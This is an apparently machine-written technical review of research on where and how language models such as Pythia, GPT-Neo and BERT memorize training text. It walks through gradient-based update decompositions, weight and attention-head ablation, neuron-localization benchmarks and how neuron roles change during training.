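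The gradient of the loss on a sequence has one number for each weight. That number is how fast the loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

### Splitting the effect of one update

Eichin's group use a method from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*. The method starts from two neighbouring sets of weights, $\theta_s$ before an update and $\theta_{s+1}$ after it, and moves from one to the other in a straight line:

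$$\theta_s(t)=\theta_s+t\,(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s),\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

At any point on this line, the loss $\ell$ on a sequence $x$ changes at a rate equal to the gradient at that point multiplied by the direction of travel. Adding up these changes over the whole line gives

$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x)=\Phi_s(x)\cdot(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s),\qquad \Phi_s(x)=\int_0^1\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_s(t);x)\,dt$$

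$\Phi_s(x)$ is the average gradient along the line. The average is necessary because the gradient changes as the weights move.

The update itself is a sum. The optimizer subtracts one vector $u_s^z$ for each training sequence $z$ in the batch, one for momentum (a running average of earlier gradients), and one for weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. If $\rho$ stands for any of these components, then $\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s=-\sum_\rho u_s^\rho$, and the change in loss becomes a sum of influences:

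$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x)=\sum_\rho \mathcal{I}_s^\rho(x),\qquad \mathcal{I}_s^\rho(x)=-\,\|\Phi_s(x)\|\;\|u_s^\rho\|\;\cos\!\big(\Phi_s(x),u_s^\rho\big)$$

The three factors in each influence are:

- test sensitivity, $\|\Phi_s(x)\|$: how strongly the loss on $x$ reacts when the weights move
- update magnitude, $\|u_s^\rho\|$: how far this component moves the weights
- directional alignment, the cosine: how far the component moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on $x$, from 1 (exactly) through 0 (no effect) to −1 (the opposite direction)

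In a hypothetical model with two weights, a sequence has an average gradient of $(3, 4)$, so the test sensitivity is 5. The batch contains the sequence, and the example omits momentum.

| Component of the update | $u$ | Magnitude | Alignment | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence itself | (0.04, 0.03) | 0.05 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| Other sequences in the batch | (−0.03, 0) | 0.03 | −0.60 | +0.09 |
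| Weight decay | (0, −0.01) | 0.01 | −0.80 | +0.04 |
| Whole update | (0.01, 0.02) | 0.022 | 0.98 | −0.11 |

Training on the sequence lowers its loss by 0.24, but the other components undo more than half of that.

We can also split the same influences by weight. The sequence's own contribution lowers the loss by $3\times0.04=0.12$ through the first weight and by $4\times0.03=0.12$ through the second. The other sequences raise it by 0.09, all through the first weight. If the first weight belonged to a lower layer and the second to an upper one, the model would be learning the sequence equally in both layers but losing most of what it learned in the lower one. Eichin's group look for patterns like this in Pythia.

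The sum is exact in theory, but a computer can only approximate the integral, using the gradient at a limited number of points. With 100 points, *ExPLAIND* reproduced every classification of three small networks. With 10 points, it matched only about 75 percent of the classifications made by one network, a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Eichin's group uses 100 points for Pythia.

### Simulating Pythia's updates

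The decomposition needs the weights immediately before and after an update. Pythia's checkpoints are mostly 1,000 updates apart, so Eichin's group simulates one update at each checkpoint. The batch contains 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data, which only the last checkpoint has trained on, plus the first 64 tokens of each sequence under study.

The *ExPLAIND* paper tested this approach on EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Simulated updates changed the loss by an average of $-6.05\times10^{-4}$, and the summed influences matched these changes with an average error of $4.46\times10^{-8}$. This confirms the arithmetic for the simulated updates but doesn't show how closely they resemble the actual training updates.

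The largest difference between the simulation and real training is the missing momentum, which EleutherAI did not publish. With Pythia's settings, the current batch supplies only a tenth of the gradient average used for each update, and earlier batches supply the rest. In real training, an exposure would therefore keep moving the weights over the next few dozen updates. The simulation includes only the first and largest contribution, and it omits the effect of the batches just before the exposure.

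The optimizer also divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Apart from a common factor, the component for a training sequence $z$ is

$$u_s^z\;\propto\;\frac{g_z}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $g_z$ is the sequence's gradient, $v$ is a running average of squared gradients, called the second moment, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since $v$ is also unpublished, Eichin's group estimate it from another 256 sequences. A plain average of squared gradients from small batches would be too high, because small batches are noisier than Pythia's batches of 1,024. They therefore estimate the mean $\bar g$ and the variance $s^2$ separately and combine them for the full batch size:

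$$\hat v=\max\!\left(\bar g^2-\frac{s^2}{256},\,0\right)+\frac{s^2}{1024}$$

The resulting error in the update is estimated at about 4 percent if the noise is normally distributed, and below 10 percent if the noise is moderately more extreme.

That may be too optimistic for the input embeddings. A token's embedding has a gradient only when the token appears in the text. If a studied sequence contains a token that is missing from the 256 sequences, the formula gives $\hat v=0$ for that token's embedding weights. This leaves only $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ in the denominator, so the calculated update can be enormous. In real training, the running average would include the token's own gradient, which would limit the update. Unless the code handles this case, the simulation will exaggerate changes to the embeddings of rare tokens.

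### A sequence's own update and everyone else's

Eichin's group apply the decomposition to the same four groups of 32 sequences as in their loss curves. For most of the training of Pythia-1B, they found these alignments:

| Group | With the sequence's own update | With updates from other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative from step 256, and increasingly so |
| Recollected | about 0.25 | around zero |
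| Both control groups | about 0.18 | around zero |

They conclude that self-alignment, a sequence's alignment with its own weight update, enables the sequence to be memorized. Relative to the size of the weight change, an exposure helps a recited sequence about twice as much as it helps a control.

Self-alignment is not 1 because the optimizer divides each number in the gradient by a different amount. For a small update, the average gradient $\Phi_s(x)$ is almost the same as the sequence's own gradient, so without the division the two directions would match. In the two-weight example, the gradient $(3, 4)$ became $(0.04, 0.03)$ because the optimizer divided the first number by 75 and the second by about 133. Self-alignment therefore mostly measures how well a gradient keeps its direction when the optimizer rescales it. If the update is small enough, self-alignment is positive for any text,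 including text the model never memorizes.

Recited sequences had the highest test sensitivity and the lowest update magnitude, so their gradients were large before the division and small after it. Such gradients must fall mainly on weights with a large $v$, where ordinary training text also produces the largest gradients. Recited text therefore seems to depend on heavily used parts of the network, which would help explain why other text interferes with it.

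#### Why recited text needs repetition

Most memorized sequences in Pythia have many copies, which Eichin's group explain using the second column of the table. Updates from other data keep damaging the model's memory of recited text, so the model needs more copies to repair it. Recollected text is stored in directions in which other updates barely move the weights, so a few exposures are enough. The effect of weight decay is consistent with this explanation, since it works against recited text throughout training, while its alignment with recollected text tends to zero in the second half.

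Repetition could also produce the negative alignment by itself. Suppose training has nearly settled, so the gradients over the whole dataset almost cancel. If a text has $n$ copies with gradient $g$ each, and all other text has a total gradient $G$, then

$$n\,g+G\approx 0\quad\Rightarrow\quad G\approx -\,n\,g$$

The rest of the data must then counteract the text's effect on the weights, in proportion to the text's number of copies. This counteracting effect would be lost in the noise of a single batch for a text with two copies, but could be easy to see for one with 10,000. Pythia's training never settles completely, but frequent text should still tend towards a balance between the effect of its own copies and that of the rest of the data.

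The duplicated controls seem to count against this, because they also have more than five copies but show no opposition. However, the two groups were not matched by number of copies, and "more than five" can mean six or many thousands. If the recited sequences have far more copies than the duplicated controls, the balance would explain both results. Plotting alignment against the number of copies would help settle the question.

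The explanation also only partly accounts for recollection. Other updates hardly affect recollected text, but they also hardly affect ordinary text, which the model does not memorize. The only difference in the table is in self-alignment (0.25 versus 0.18). Near-copies could also explain why other updates have so little net effect on recollected text, if the help from similar text roughly cancels the harm from unrelated text.

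Eichin's group report that other data and weight decay damage memorization less as models grow. In the 6.9B model, the largest they studied, weight decay slightly helped memorization on average. They offer this trend as an explanation for why larger models forget less.

### Lower layers and MLP blocks

The influences are spread across all layers but concentrated in some. In Pythia-1B, the loss on memorized sequences is most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training, and self-alignment is also highest there. Other training data damages recited text mainly through changes to layers 0 to 3, the lowest quarter of the network.

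High sensitivity alone would be weak evidence, because a change in a low layer affects the input of every layer above it, whatever the text. The comparison by type of weight is stronger evidence because it includes the controls. MLP blocks contribute the most to the self-alignment of memorized sequences, and roughly half as much to the self-alignment of the controls. The attention projections also contribute much more for memorized text. MLP blocks would contribute a lot for any text because they contain about two thirds of the weights in each Pythia layer, but their size is the same for all four groups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

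Most of the controls' self-alignment comes from the input embeddings, where the simulated updates also make the largest changes. The estimate of $v$ may be partly responsible. If ordinary text contains more rare tokens than memorized text, exaggerated embedding updates would dominate its self-alignment and could explain some of the gap between the groups. Repeating the comparison without the embeddings could test this.

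### Setting influential weights to zero

The *ExPLAIND* paper acknowledges that its method is not designed to provide causal explanations. The influences describe how an update changed the loss, but not what would happen if the weights involved were missing. Eichin's group therefore tested the finished models by removing weights:

1. For each weight, they added up the self-influences of the 64 memorized sequences, from the start of training to a chosen checkpoint.
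2. They ranked the weights by how much they had helped to lower the loss.
3. They set the highest-ranked weights in the finished model to zero and repeated the extraction test.

Their first attempt failed because the ranking consisted mostly of embedding weights. As they removed more of these weights, the model lost its general ability at the same rate as its memorized sequences. They concluded that the large influences in the embeddings are a by-product of training and not a cause of memorization, so they left the embeddings out of the main experiment.

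Removing the top 0.02 percent of the remaining weights (about 160,000 of some 800 million), as ranked at step 2,000, brought the number of extractable sequences in Pythia-1B close to zero. With rankings from later in training, removing a tenth as many weights was enough. Results were similar for the models up to 2.8B.

Most of the removed weights were in the attention layers, although the MLP blocks contribute most to self-alignment. Both can be true if the MLP blocks have many weights that each matter a little, while the attention layers have a few that matter a lot. The answer to where a model memorizes therefore depends partly on whether one adds up the contributions of all the weights or ranks the weights individually.

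#### One attention head

Recited sequences also aligned with each other, meaning that an update on one tended to help the others. Until about step 20,000, this alignment came largely from attention in the lower layers. Eichin's group took this as a sign of a shared mechanism and looked for the attention head responsible by zeroing the heads in the three attention layers with the highest alignment, one at a time.

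Most heads could be removed individually with little effect, but without head 0 in layer 0, Pythia-1B could reproduce only 5 of the 32 recited sequences and 1 of the 32 recollected ones. Removing a single head also disrupted reproduction in the smaller models. No such head was found in the models from 1.4B upwards, where the alignment between sequences shifts to higher layers. Eichin's group suggest that larger models have several copies of the mechanism, though the search covered only three layers and removed only one head at a time.

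### What the controls can show

Removing enough weights would stop any model from reciting anything, so Eichin's group also measured the loss on the control sequences. The largest removals damaged the model overall. Smaller ones raised the control loss by less than 0.1, meaning the typical probability of the true token fell by less than 10 percent. Removing the single head raised the control loss by about 0.25 and lowered that probability by about 22 percent, which is considerable given that all the other heads remained.

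The main comparison also applies a strict extraction test to the memorized sequences but measures the controls by loss, which changes gradually. If the removal made the model choose the wrong token at a random 10 percent of positions, only about 3 percent of the memorized sequences would still pass the test. The same damage to the controls could raise their loss only modestly. Eichin's group also recorded token accuracy and loss for the memorized sequences, and how many generated tokens changed in the controls, which allow a fairer comparison than extraction counts.

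The success of the step 2,000 ranking is a reason to doubt that these weights store the sequences. The model had completed only 1.4 percent of its training by then, so it had not yet trained on most of the recollected sequences and could not have stored them. The ranking was still possible because the exposures were simulated. The finished model's dependence on the same weights suggests that they do something required for recalling many sequences, such as finding the relevant words in the prompt.

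Eichin's group also tested the removal on the same 64 sequences they had used to choose the weights. Testing it on other memorized sequences would show how general the effect is. If the model could no longer recall those either, the weights would probably belong to a shared mechanism for recall, whereas intact recall would be much better evidence that the weights hold something specific to the first 64.

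### Memorized paragraphs in GPT-Neo

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) had already found an important attention head in an early layer of GPT-Neo 125M, a small, older EleutherAI model also trained on the Pile. They compared 442 paragraphs whose next 50 tokens the model could reproduce from a 50-token prompt with 12,422 for which it got at most the first 10 tokens right.

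The gradients of memorized paragraphs were concentrated in lower layers than those of non-memorized paragraphs. The value projection of head 2 in layer 1 stood out. This head gives most of its attention to the rarest words in the prompt, and its attention to a token has a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token is. Stoehr's group suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest.

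Their experiments, which replaced one prompt token at a time with a random one, fit this idea. In one newsletter notice, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt caused the model to get 45 of the 50 memorized tokens wrong. On average, though, memorized continuations were harder to disrupt than others.

Stoehr's group then fine-tuned the model to make the memorized paragraphs less likely without changing its other predictions. Changing only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients worked at least as well as changing all of them, but changing a random 0.1 percent did not work. The selected weights could lie anywhere in the network except the embeddings and a few other parameters, although Eichin's group describe the method as fine-tuning a single attention head.

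In both studies, memorization is spread over many components, the lower layers matter most, and one early head has an unusually large effect. This head is in the second layer of GPT-Neo and the first layer of Pythia-1B. Eichin's group did not test whether Pythia's head attends to rare words, as GPT-Neo's does, which would show whether the two heads do the same job.

The evidence from fine-tuning has a weakness. Weights with large gradients are by definition the ones that change the loss fastest, so fine-tuning them could stop the model from producing a paragraph by making another continuation more likely, without removing what it had stored. Stoehr's group also tried activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another, and identified different components.

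### Testing the methods themselves

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023), Chang, Thomason and Jia tested five methods for finding the MLP neurons responsible for a memorized sequence. They used one benchmark where the correct neurons were known and another with text that models had memorized naturally.

For the first, they took sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data was collected. They picked a small random set of neurons and trained only those neurons' vectors until the model had memorized one sentence. Each method then had to find the trained neurons. When 1 percent of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B had been trained, the best method, Hard Concrete, found 37 percent of the trained neurons by selecting 1 percent of all neurons, and 76 percent by selecting 5 percent. Random selection would find 1 and 5 percent.

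Hard Concrete learns an on-off switch for each neuron and looks for the smallest set of neurons that keeps the loss on the sequence low. Slimming is similar but allows switches that are partly on. Integrated gradients adds up a neuron's gradients as its activation increases from zero to its normal value. The activations method ranks neurons by how much they add to the output.

For the second benchmark, Chang and colleagues used 505 sequences that each Pythia model had memorized. They switched off the neurons a method had chosen for one sequence and measured the effect on that sequence, the other memorized sequences, and ordinary text. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B with 0.5 percent of the neurons in each layer switched off.

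| Method | Token accuracy, chosen sequence (points) | Token accuracy, other memorized sequences (points) | Change in perplexity, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 | 0.52 |
| Slimming | −48.7 | −11.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activations | −26.8 | −8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random neurons | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 |

The methods find neurons that matter more for one sequence than for the others, but none finds neurons that matter only for that sequence. The more a method harms recall of the chosen sequence, the more it tends to harm recall of the rest. In GPT2-XL, an older model from OpenAI, switching off the neurons identified for one postal address also damaged recall of other addresses. The methods may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. Some neurons are active throughout text of one kind, such as German,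 and switching one of those off would affect many sequences.

Unlike Eichin's experiment, this benchmark measures the damage to memorized sequences that weren't used to choose the neurons. It also uses token accuracy for both groups, so the strict extraction threshold can't exaggerate the difference.

Chang's group agree with Eichin's that memorization is spread over many layers. In GPT2-XL, removing a fixed number of neurons impaired recall of the chosen sequence much more when the neurons came from many layers than when they all came from one. The exception was the lowest layer, where removing neurons also impaired recall of all the other memorized sequences. Chang's group inferred that the lowest layers do general processing that every sequence needs, and left the lowest one out of their main test. Eichin's group interpret a similar result in attention as a mechanism for memorization,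 and the evidence so far fits both explanations.

The studies also examined different parts of the network. Chang's group looked only at MLP neurons and Dentan's group only at attention weights, so neither can rule out storage elsewhere. Dentan's group describe their localization as indirect because it relies on image classifiers trained on the attention weights.

### Many ways to stop recitation

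Removing certain weights can prove that they stored the memorized text only if removing quite different weights leaves the text intact. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, provide a way to check this. They looked for attention heads that Pythia-2.8B and 6.9B could do without on a standard test, removed them, and counted how many of 20,000 memorized sequences each model could still reproduce. They chose the heads once using WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and once using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They also tried removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

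| Pythia-2.8B | Heads removed (of 1,024) | Sequences still extractable | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0 | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| Heads WikiText does not need | 396 | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| Random heads | 396 | 4,326 | 18.30 |
| Heads LAMBADA does not need | 249 | 6,995 | not reported |

The two tests selected different sets of attention heads, but removing either set, or randomly chosen heads, prevented most of the recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is distributed across the attention mechanism. Their results also show that word-for-word reproduction is fragile, since removing heads in many different places can interrupt it.

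Although perplexity on WikiText improved, the heads may still have been useful for other text. The researchers chose them to suit WikiText, which lacks the licence notices, web pages and other material found in memorized sequences from the Pile.

The models' confidence suggests that some memory survived the removal. The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens at each generated position. On memorized sequences, the average gap in Pythia-2.8B fell from 8.79 to 3.60, which lowers the odds of the top token over the second from about 6,600:1 to about 37:1. On other text, it fell only from 2.01 to 1.86. After the removal, the model could no longer reproduce most of the memorized text without error, but it was still more confident on that text than on other text.

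### Fixing the location in advance

Nobody knows where a naturally trained model stores a sequence, so localization methods are hard to verify. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one method against another doesn't solve this problem, because both may be wrong even when they agree.

Researchers can instead choose where information will be stored before training the model on it. In one experiment, they continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and invented people's personal details. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. The models learned many of the details and kept most of their general ability.

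Boglioni and colleagues then applied leading methods for making a model forget. These often stopped the model from giving the details, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and the details could be recovered. When the researchers targeted the weights known to hold the details, even a simple method removed them well and made them much harder to recover. A model can therefore stop producing information it still holds, so zeroing weights in Pythia may suppress a memorized sequence without removing it.

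The artificial locations may not resemble natural ones, because ordinary training is unlikely to store a passage in random weights scattered through the network. Other weights may also learn to help retrieve it. Still, the same procedure would work on Pythia. Researchers could continue training from a checkpoint, confine some new passages to known weights, and check whether Eichin's method ranks those weights highly. If removing the top-ranked weights stopped recitation but most of them lay outside the chosen set, the method would be identifying weights that help recall the passages instead of those that store them.

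## How neuron roles change during training

Removing weights from a finished model shows what the model relies on at the end of training, but the same weights may have done something different earlier. Researchers who followed individual neurons through Pythia's checkpoints found such changes. In the smallest model, for example, many neurons briefly distinguish German from English early in training. These studies measured how well the model predicts text in general. Zhang and colleagues write that neurons of this sort drive memorization in Pythia, but the work they cite does not show this. No published study seems to have followed the same neurons and the same memorized sequences across Pythia's checkpoints.

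### Probing and ablation

A neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP block computes at each token. Researchers have to infer its role. They use probing to learn what its activation reveals about the text, and ablation to measure how much worse the model predicts without it.

To probe for German, a researcher records the neuron's activation on German and English text and looks for the cut-off that best separates the two. The usual score is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

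$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect separation has an F1 of 1. If half the examples are German, a program that always answers "German" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. A score of 0.85 is only 0.18 above that baseline.

In an ablation experiment, researchers fix a neuron's activation at a constant value, either zero or its average on some comparison text, and measure how much the loss rises. Fixing a German-detecting neuron at its average on English text removes the information that the text is German but keeps any constant contribution that later layers rely on.

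The two tests can give different results. A neuron that tracks German perfectly has a high F1, but ablating it changes nothing if the rest of the network doesn't use it. F1 can also be low for a neuron that matters a great deal for German, if that neuron is also active on many other things.

### Single features and whole contexts

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) probed seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters, for more than 100 features. The paper defines a feature as a property of the text that most people would recognize, such as being in French. It calls a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

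The early layers contain many polysemantic neurons. One in the 70M model responds to the phrase "prime factors" and to many unrelated word combinations. A model can still detect a specific phrase by combining several such neurons. Gurnee's group found three neurons that each responded to "social security" among other things, and the sum of their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from all the other text the group examined. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, but the features interfere with each other.

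Context neurons are active throughout one kind of text. Gurnee and colleagues found them mostly in the middle layers, including neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents. One neuron in the 1B model is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. The researchers suggest that context neurons help the model distinguish between uses of the same token in different kinds of text.

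Setting one context neuron to zero in the 70M model raised the loss on French sequences by an average of 8 percent and left other text almost unaffected. In the 6.9B model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. The effect was roughly 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has roughly 40 times as many neurons (about 524,000, compared with 12,000). Larger models may spread the same information over more neurons, but a comparison of one neuron from each model is too little evidence to establish that.

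Gurnee's group warn that proving a neuron is monosemantic is extremely hard. Their French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many of their code neurons are inactive in code comments. They ran the experiments on the preliminary v0 models, so a neuron's number in their paper may not refer to the same neuron in the current suite.

An 8 percent rise in loss is weak evidence about whether the model can still recite memorized text. If the model gives a memorized token a probability of 0.95, an 8 percent higher loss lowers that to about 0.946, and the token still ranks first. The effect could be much larger on particular tokens, but Gurnee and colleagues measured average loss over whole sequences and did not report whether the model could still reproduce any passage word for word.

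### The claim that such neurons drive memorization

In their review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues write that three papers "isolated specific neurons driving memorization" in Pythia models. They say these papers distinguished "unary" neurons, which are specific to a feature, from "multary" neurons, which are active in a context. Zhang and colleagues' own experiments compare the text that models generate and do not test any neurons.

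The three papers are the one by Gurnee's group, *DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), and *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024).

| Paper | Model | What the neurons do | Test of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | respond to features of the text | none reported |
| Wu and colleagues | BERT, trained further on emails | contribute to predicting names and phone numbers | how highly the model ranks the true number |
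| Hintersdorf and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | trigger copies of training images | how similar the generated images are |

Only Gurnee's group studied Pythia, and they looked for features, not memorized passages. The pairing of "unary" and "multary" neurons also doesn't match their paper, which presents context neurons as a family of monosemantic neurons. A neuron for French, for example, is both specific to one feature and active across a whole context. The opposite of monosemantic is polysemantic.

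Wu's group did study memorization, but in BERT, a language model from Google that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They trained it further on emails from the energy company Enron and used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to private details. They measured the risk by exposure,

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal{R}|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible phone numbers and the rank is the true number's place when the model orders them all by probability. One point less exposure means that the true number's rank has doubled.

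Switching off the chosen neurons lowered the average exposure of 20 phone numbers from 15.5 to 9.8. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it to 12.5, a drop more than half as large. The chosen neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but recall of the phone numbers is also easy to disrupt, as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found when they removed random attention heads from Pythia.

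Hintersdorf's group studied Stable Diffusion, which turns written prompts into images. They looked for neurons whose activation on a memorized prompt was far from their average on other prompts, switched them off, and then switched them back on one at a time to see which were responsible for the copying. In many cases, one or a few neurons were enough to make the model reproduce a training image. The researchers add that these neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out, so even when one neuron is enough, it does not contain the image.

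Two of the three papers show that particular neurons matter for copying, but in other kinds of model. The third shows that Pythia has neurons for particular features and contexts. The best evidence for memorization neurons in Pythia is still the benchmark by Chang, Thomason and Jia, who tested only fully trained models.

#### Privacy neurons during training

Wu's group also found that their privacy neurons became more concentrated in BERT's deep layers as it trained on the emails. After one pass through the data, about 40 percent of them were in the top layer. The share in the deep layers rose to 60 percent after three passes and 80 percent after six, and had barely changed by the ninth. The researchers take this as a sign that memorization had settled.

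Their exposure measurements suggest otherwise. The exposure of the phone numbers stayed low at first and rose steeply only after the tenth pass, when the distribution of neurons over the layers had already stopped changing. So in the one case where researchers tracked both neuron locations and memorization, the two changed at different times. The earlier change in neuron locations may have made the later memorization possible, or the ranking may reflect how BERT adapts to emails in general.

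### A German neuron and the phrases that depend on it

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed a context neuron through the training of Pythia-70M. This is neuron 669 in layer 3, the fourth of the model's six layers, and it is active on German text. They measured three things at successive checkpoints:

- how well the neuron distinguishes German from English, using 20,000 recorded activations, of which 4,000 served as the test set
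- how well the model predicts German text and a set of 189 common German trigrams (runs of three tokens)
- how much worse those predictions become when the neuron is fixed at its average on English text

The text came from the European Parliament section of the Pile. In the finished model, ablating the neuron raised the loss on German text by more than 10 percent.

The German neuron affects the model's predictions both directly and through later layers. The direct effect comes from the vector it adds to the model's final output, which makes common German tokens more likely and leaves common English ones almost unchanged. The indirect effect comes from neurons in later layers that respond to the start of a common German phrase and raise the probability of its next token, but only when the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call this arrangement a contextual n-gram circuit.

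The experiment separated the direct and indirect effects of ablating the German neuron by combining activations from different runs of the model. The direct effect was the damage when the neuron was ablated but all the later layers were given their activations from a normal run. The indirect effect was the damage when the neuron was intact but the later layers were given their activations from a run in which it was ablated. For the selected trigrams, most of the damage was indirect.

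#### Separate parts that join later

Quirke and colleagues number their checkpoints without giving training steps. Checkpoint 10 is step 512 if the numbering starts at zero and includes all 154 checkpoints, or about step 10,000 if it includes only the evenly spaced ones. The first reading is much more likely, because they report that the changes around checkpoint 10 coincided with the learning-rate warm-up, which takes up the first 1 percent of Pythia's training, or 1,430 steps. The steps in this table are based on that reading.

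| Checkpoint | Likely step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | the model learns most of the trigrams, and many neurons distinguish German from English |
| 13 | 3,000 | the main German neuron reaches an F1 of 0.9 |
| 20 | 10,000 | ablating it raises the loss on German text by 0.4 percent |
| 30 | 20,000 | its F1 reaches 0.97 |
| 100 | 90,000 | ablating it raises the loss on German text by over 10 percent |

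The model learned the trigrams and the German neuron at about the same time but independently. Until about checkpoint 30, ablating the neuron barely affected the loss on the trigrams. The model's trigram predictions then gradually came to depend on the neuron, until ablating it more than doubled the loss. Doubling the loss squares a token's probability, so 0.7 would fall to 0.49. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit because the model builds it from parts it already has.

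The gradual growth is probably real, because the effect on ordinary German text also grew, from 0.4 to more than 10 percent, and that text was not selected for its dependence on the neuron. But part of the growth for the 189 trigrams may come from how the researchers chose them. They searched for examples where ablation caused a large loss through the indirect path, which selects phrases that depend strongly on the neuron. If they made the selection with the finished model, it would exaggerate the growth, as selecting sequences at the last checkpoint did in Leybzon and Kervadec's OLMo plot. The size of the growth for these trigrams is therefore weak evidence about German phrases in general.

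It is unclear why the circuit forms, because the model's loss on the trigrams hardly improved while the dependence grew. The researchers speculate that the circuit reduces interference. For example, the word "die" is an article in German and a verb in English. A neuron that completes German phrases might respond slightly to "die" in an English sentence and add noise to the prediction. If that neuron can respond only when the German neuron is active, the noise disappears.

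Removing part of a finished model may not show how the model first learned a prediction. In Pythia-70M, removing the German neuron at the end of training severely damages predictions that the model had learned without it. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude that it had learned those predictions through this neuron. Similarly, the attention head that Pythia-1B needs to recite memorized passages may have become necessary long after the model first learned some of them.

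#### The end of warm-up

The model's loss on English also fell rapidly around checkpoint 10, so the change was not specific to German. Quirke and colleagues describe a general transition in which the model acquired most of its abilities. They suggest that learning-rate warm-up might partly explain this transition, because the rate is so low at the start of training that the weights can hardly move. The learning rate would have reached about 36 percent of its peak at step 512, and it peaks between checkpoints 11 and 12.

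If the warm-up sets the timing, the transition reflects EleutherAI's choice of setting rather than a natural stage of learning. Retraining the 70M model with a warm-up half or twice as long would test this. The transition would move with the warm-up if the learning rate controls it, and stay at about the same number of training sequences if it depends on how much text the model has seen.

#### German neurons that the model later unlearns

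Quirke and colleagues also counted every neuron that reached an F1 of 0.85 for German at any checkpoint. They found 229, or nearly 2 percent of the model's neurons. Most reached their highest score around checkpoint 10 and lost most of it by checkpoint 15 (about step 5,000).

Many neurons distinguished German briefly. Choosing neurons by their best score would produce some decline on either side of the peak even if the scores only fluctuated, but it would not make most of the peaks fall at the same checkpoint. Random error is also far too small to explain a large drop, because each score is based on 4,000 test examples.

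Ablating these neurons one at a time mostly had no noticeable effect on the loss for either language, so by that test most of them never had a role in predicting German. This may be because several of them carried the same information, so removing any one changed little. Ablating all 229 together at checkpoint 10 could test this. Quirke and colleagues don't know why the neurons form, but note that image classifiers also have neurons that respond to one class early in training and lose this selectivity later.

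The experiments cover one language in the smallest Pythia model. Larger models memorize much more, and a context neuron in the 6.9B model has a far smaller effect, so the pattern may not hold at larger sizes.

### Neurons with a large effect on rare tokens

If a model identifies memorized passages by their rare words, as Stoehr's group suggest, neurons that affect rare tokens may matter for memorization. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for neurons with an unusually large effect on rare tokens in Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and three sizes of GPT-2. They examined only the last MLP block, whose output goes straight into the prediction of the next token. For each neuron $i$, they replaced its activation $n_i$ with its average $\bar n_i$ and measured the average absolute change in loss:

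$$\Delta\text{loss}(i)=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\ell(x)-\ell\big(\tilde x^{(i)}\big)\right|,\qquad \tilde x^{(i)}=x+(\bar n_i-n_i)\,w_i$$

Here $x$ is the model's final vector at a token, $w_i$ is the vector that the neuron scales, and $\ell$ is the loss. The test used 25,088 tokens from C4, a collection of web text, and kept only correctly spelled English words from the rarer half of the vocabulary.

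Because the measure takes absolute values, a neuron that makes rare tokens more likely can get the same score as one that makes them less likely. The researchers therefore divide the influential neurons into a boosting group and a suppressing group.

They ranked the neurons by influence and found three "phases". These are ranges in the ranking, not periods of training, although an appendix describes them as stages of development. In the middle range, influence follows a power law:

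$$\log|\Delta\text{loss}|\approx-\kappa\,\log(\text{rank})+\beta$$

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope $-\kappa$. About 11 percent of the neurons lie on it. The top 1.7 percent have more influence than the line predicts and form what the researchers call a plateau. The remaining 87.4 percent have less, and their influence falls off quickly.

The plateau develops during training. At early checkpoints, the most influential neurons lie on the same line as the middle range. They gradually rise above it, and the group grows as training continues. The paper compares the boundary between the lower two ranges to a phase transition in physics, but the plateau appears without a sudden change. Its development resembles the slow growth of the German neuron's importance more than the burst of learning during warm-up.

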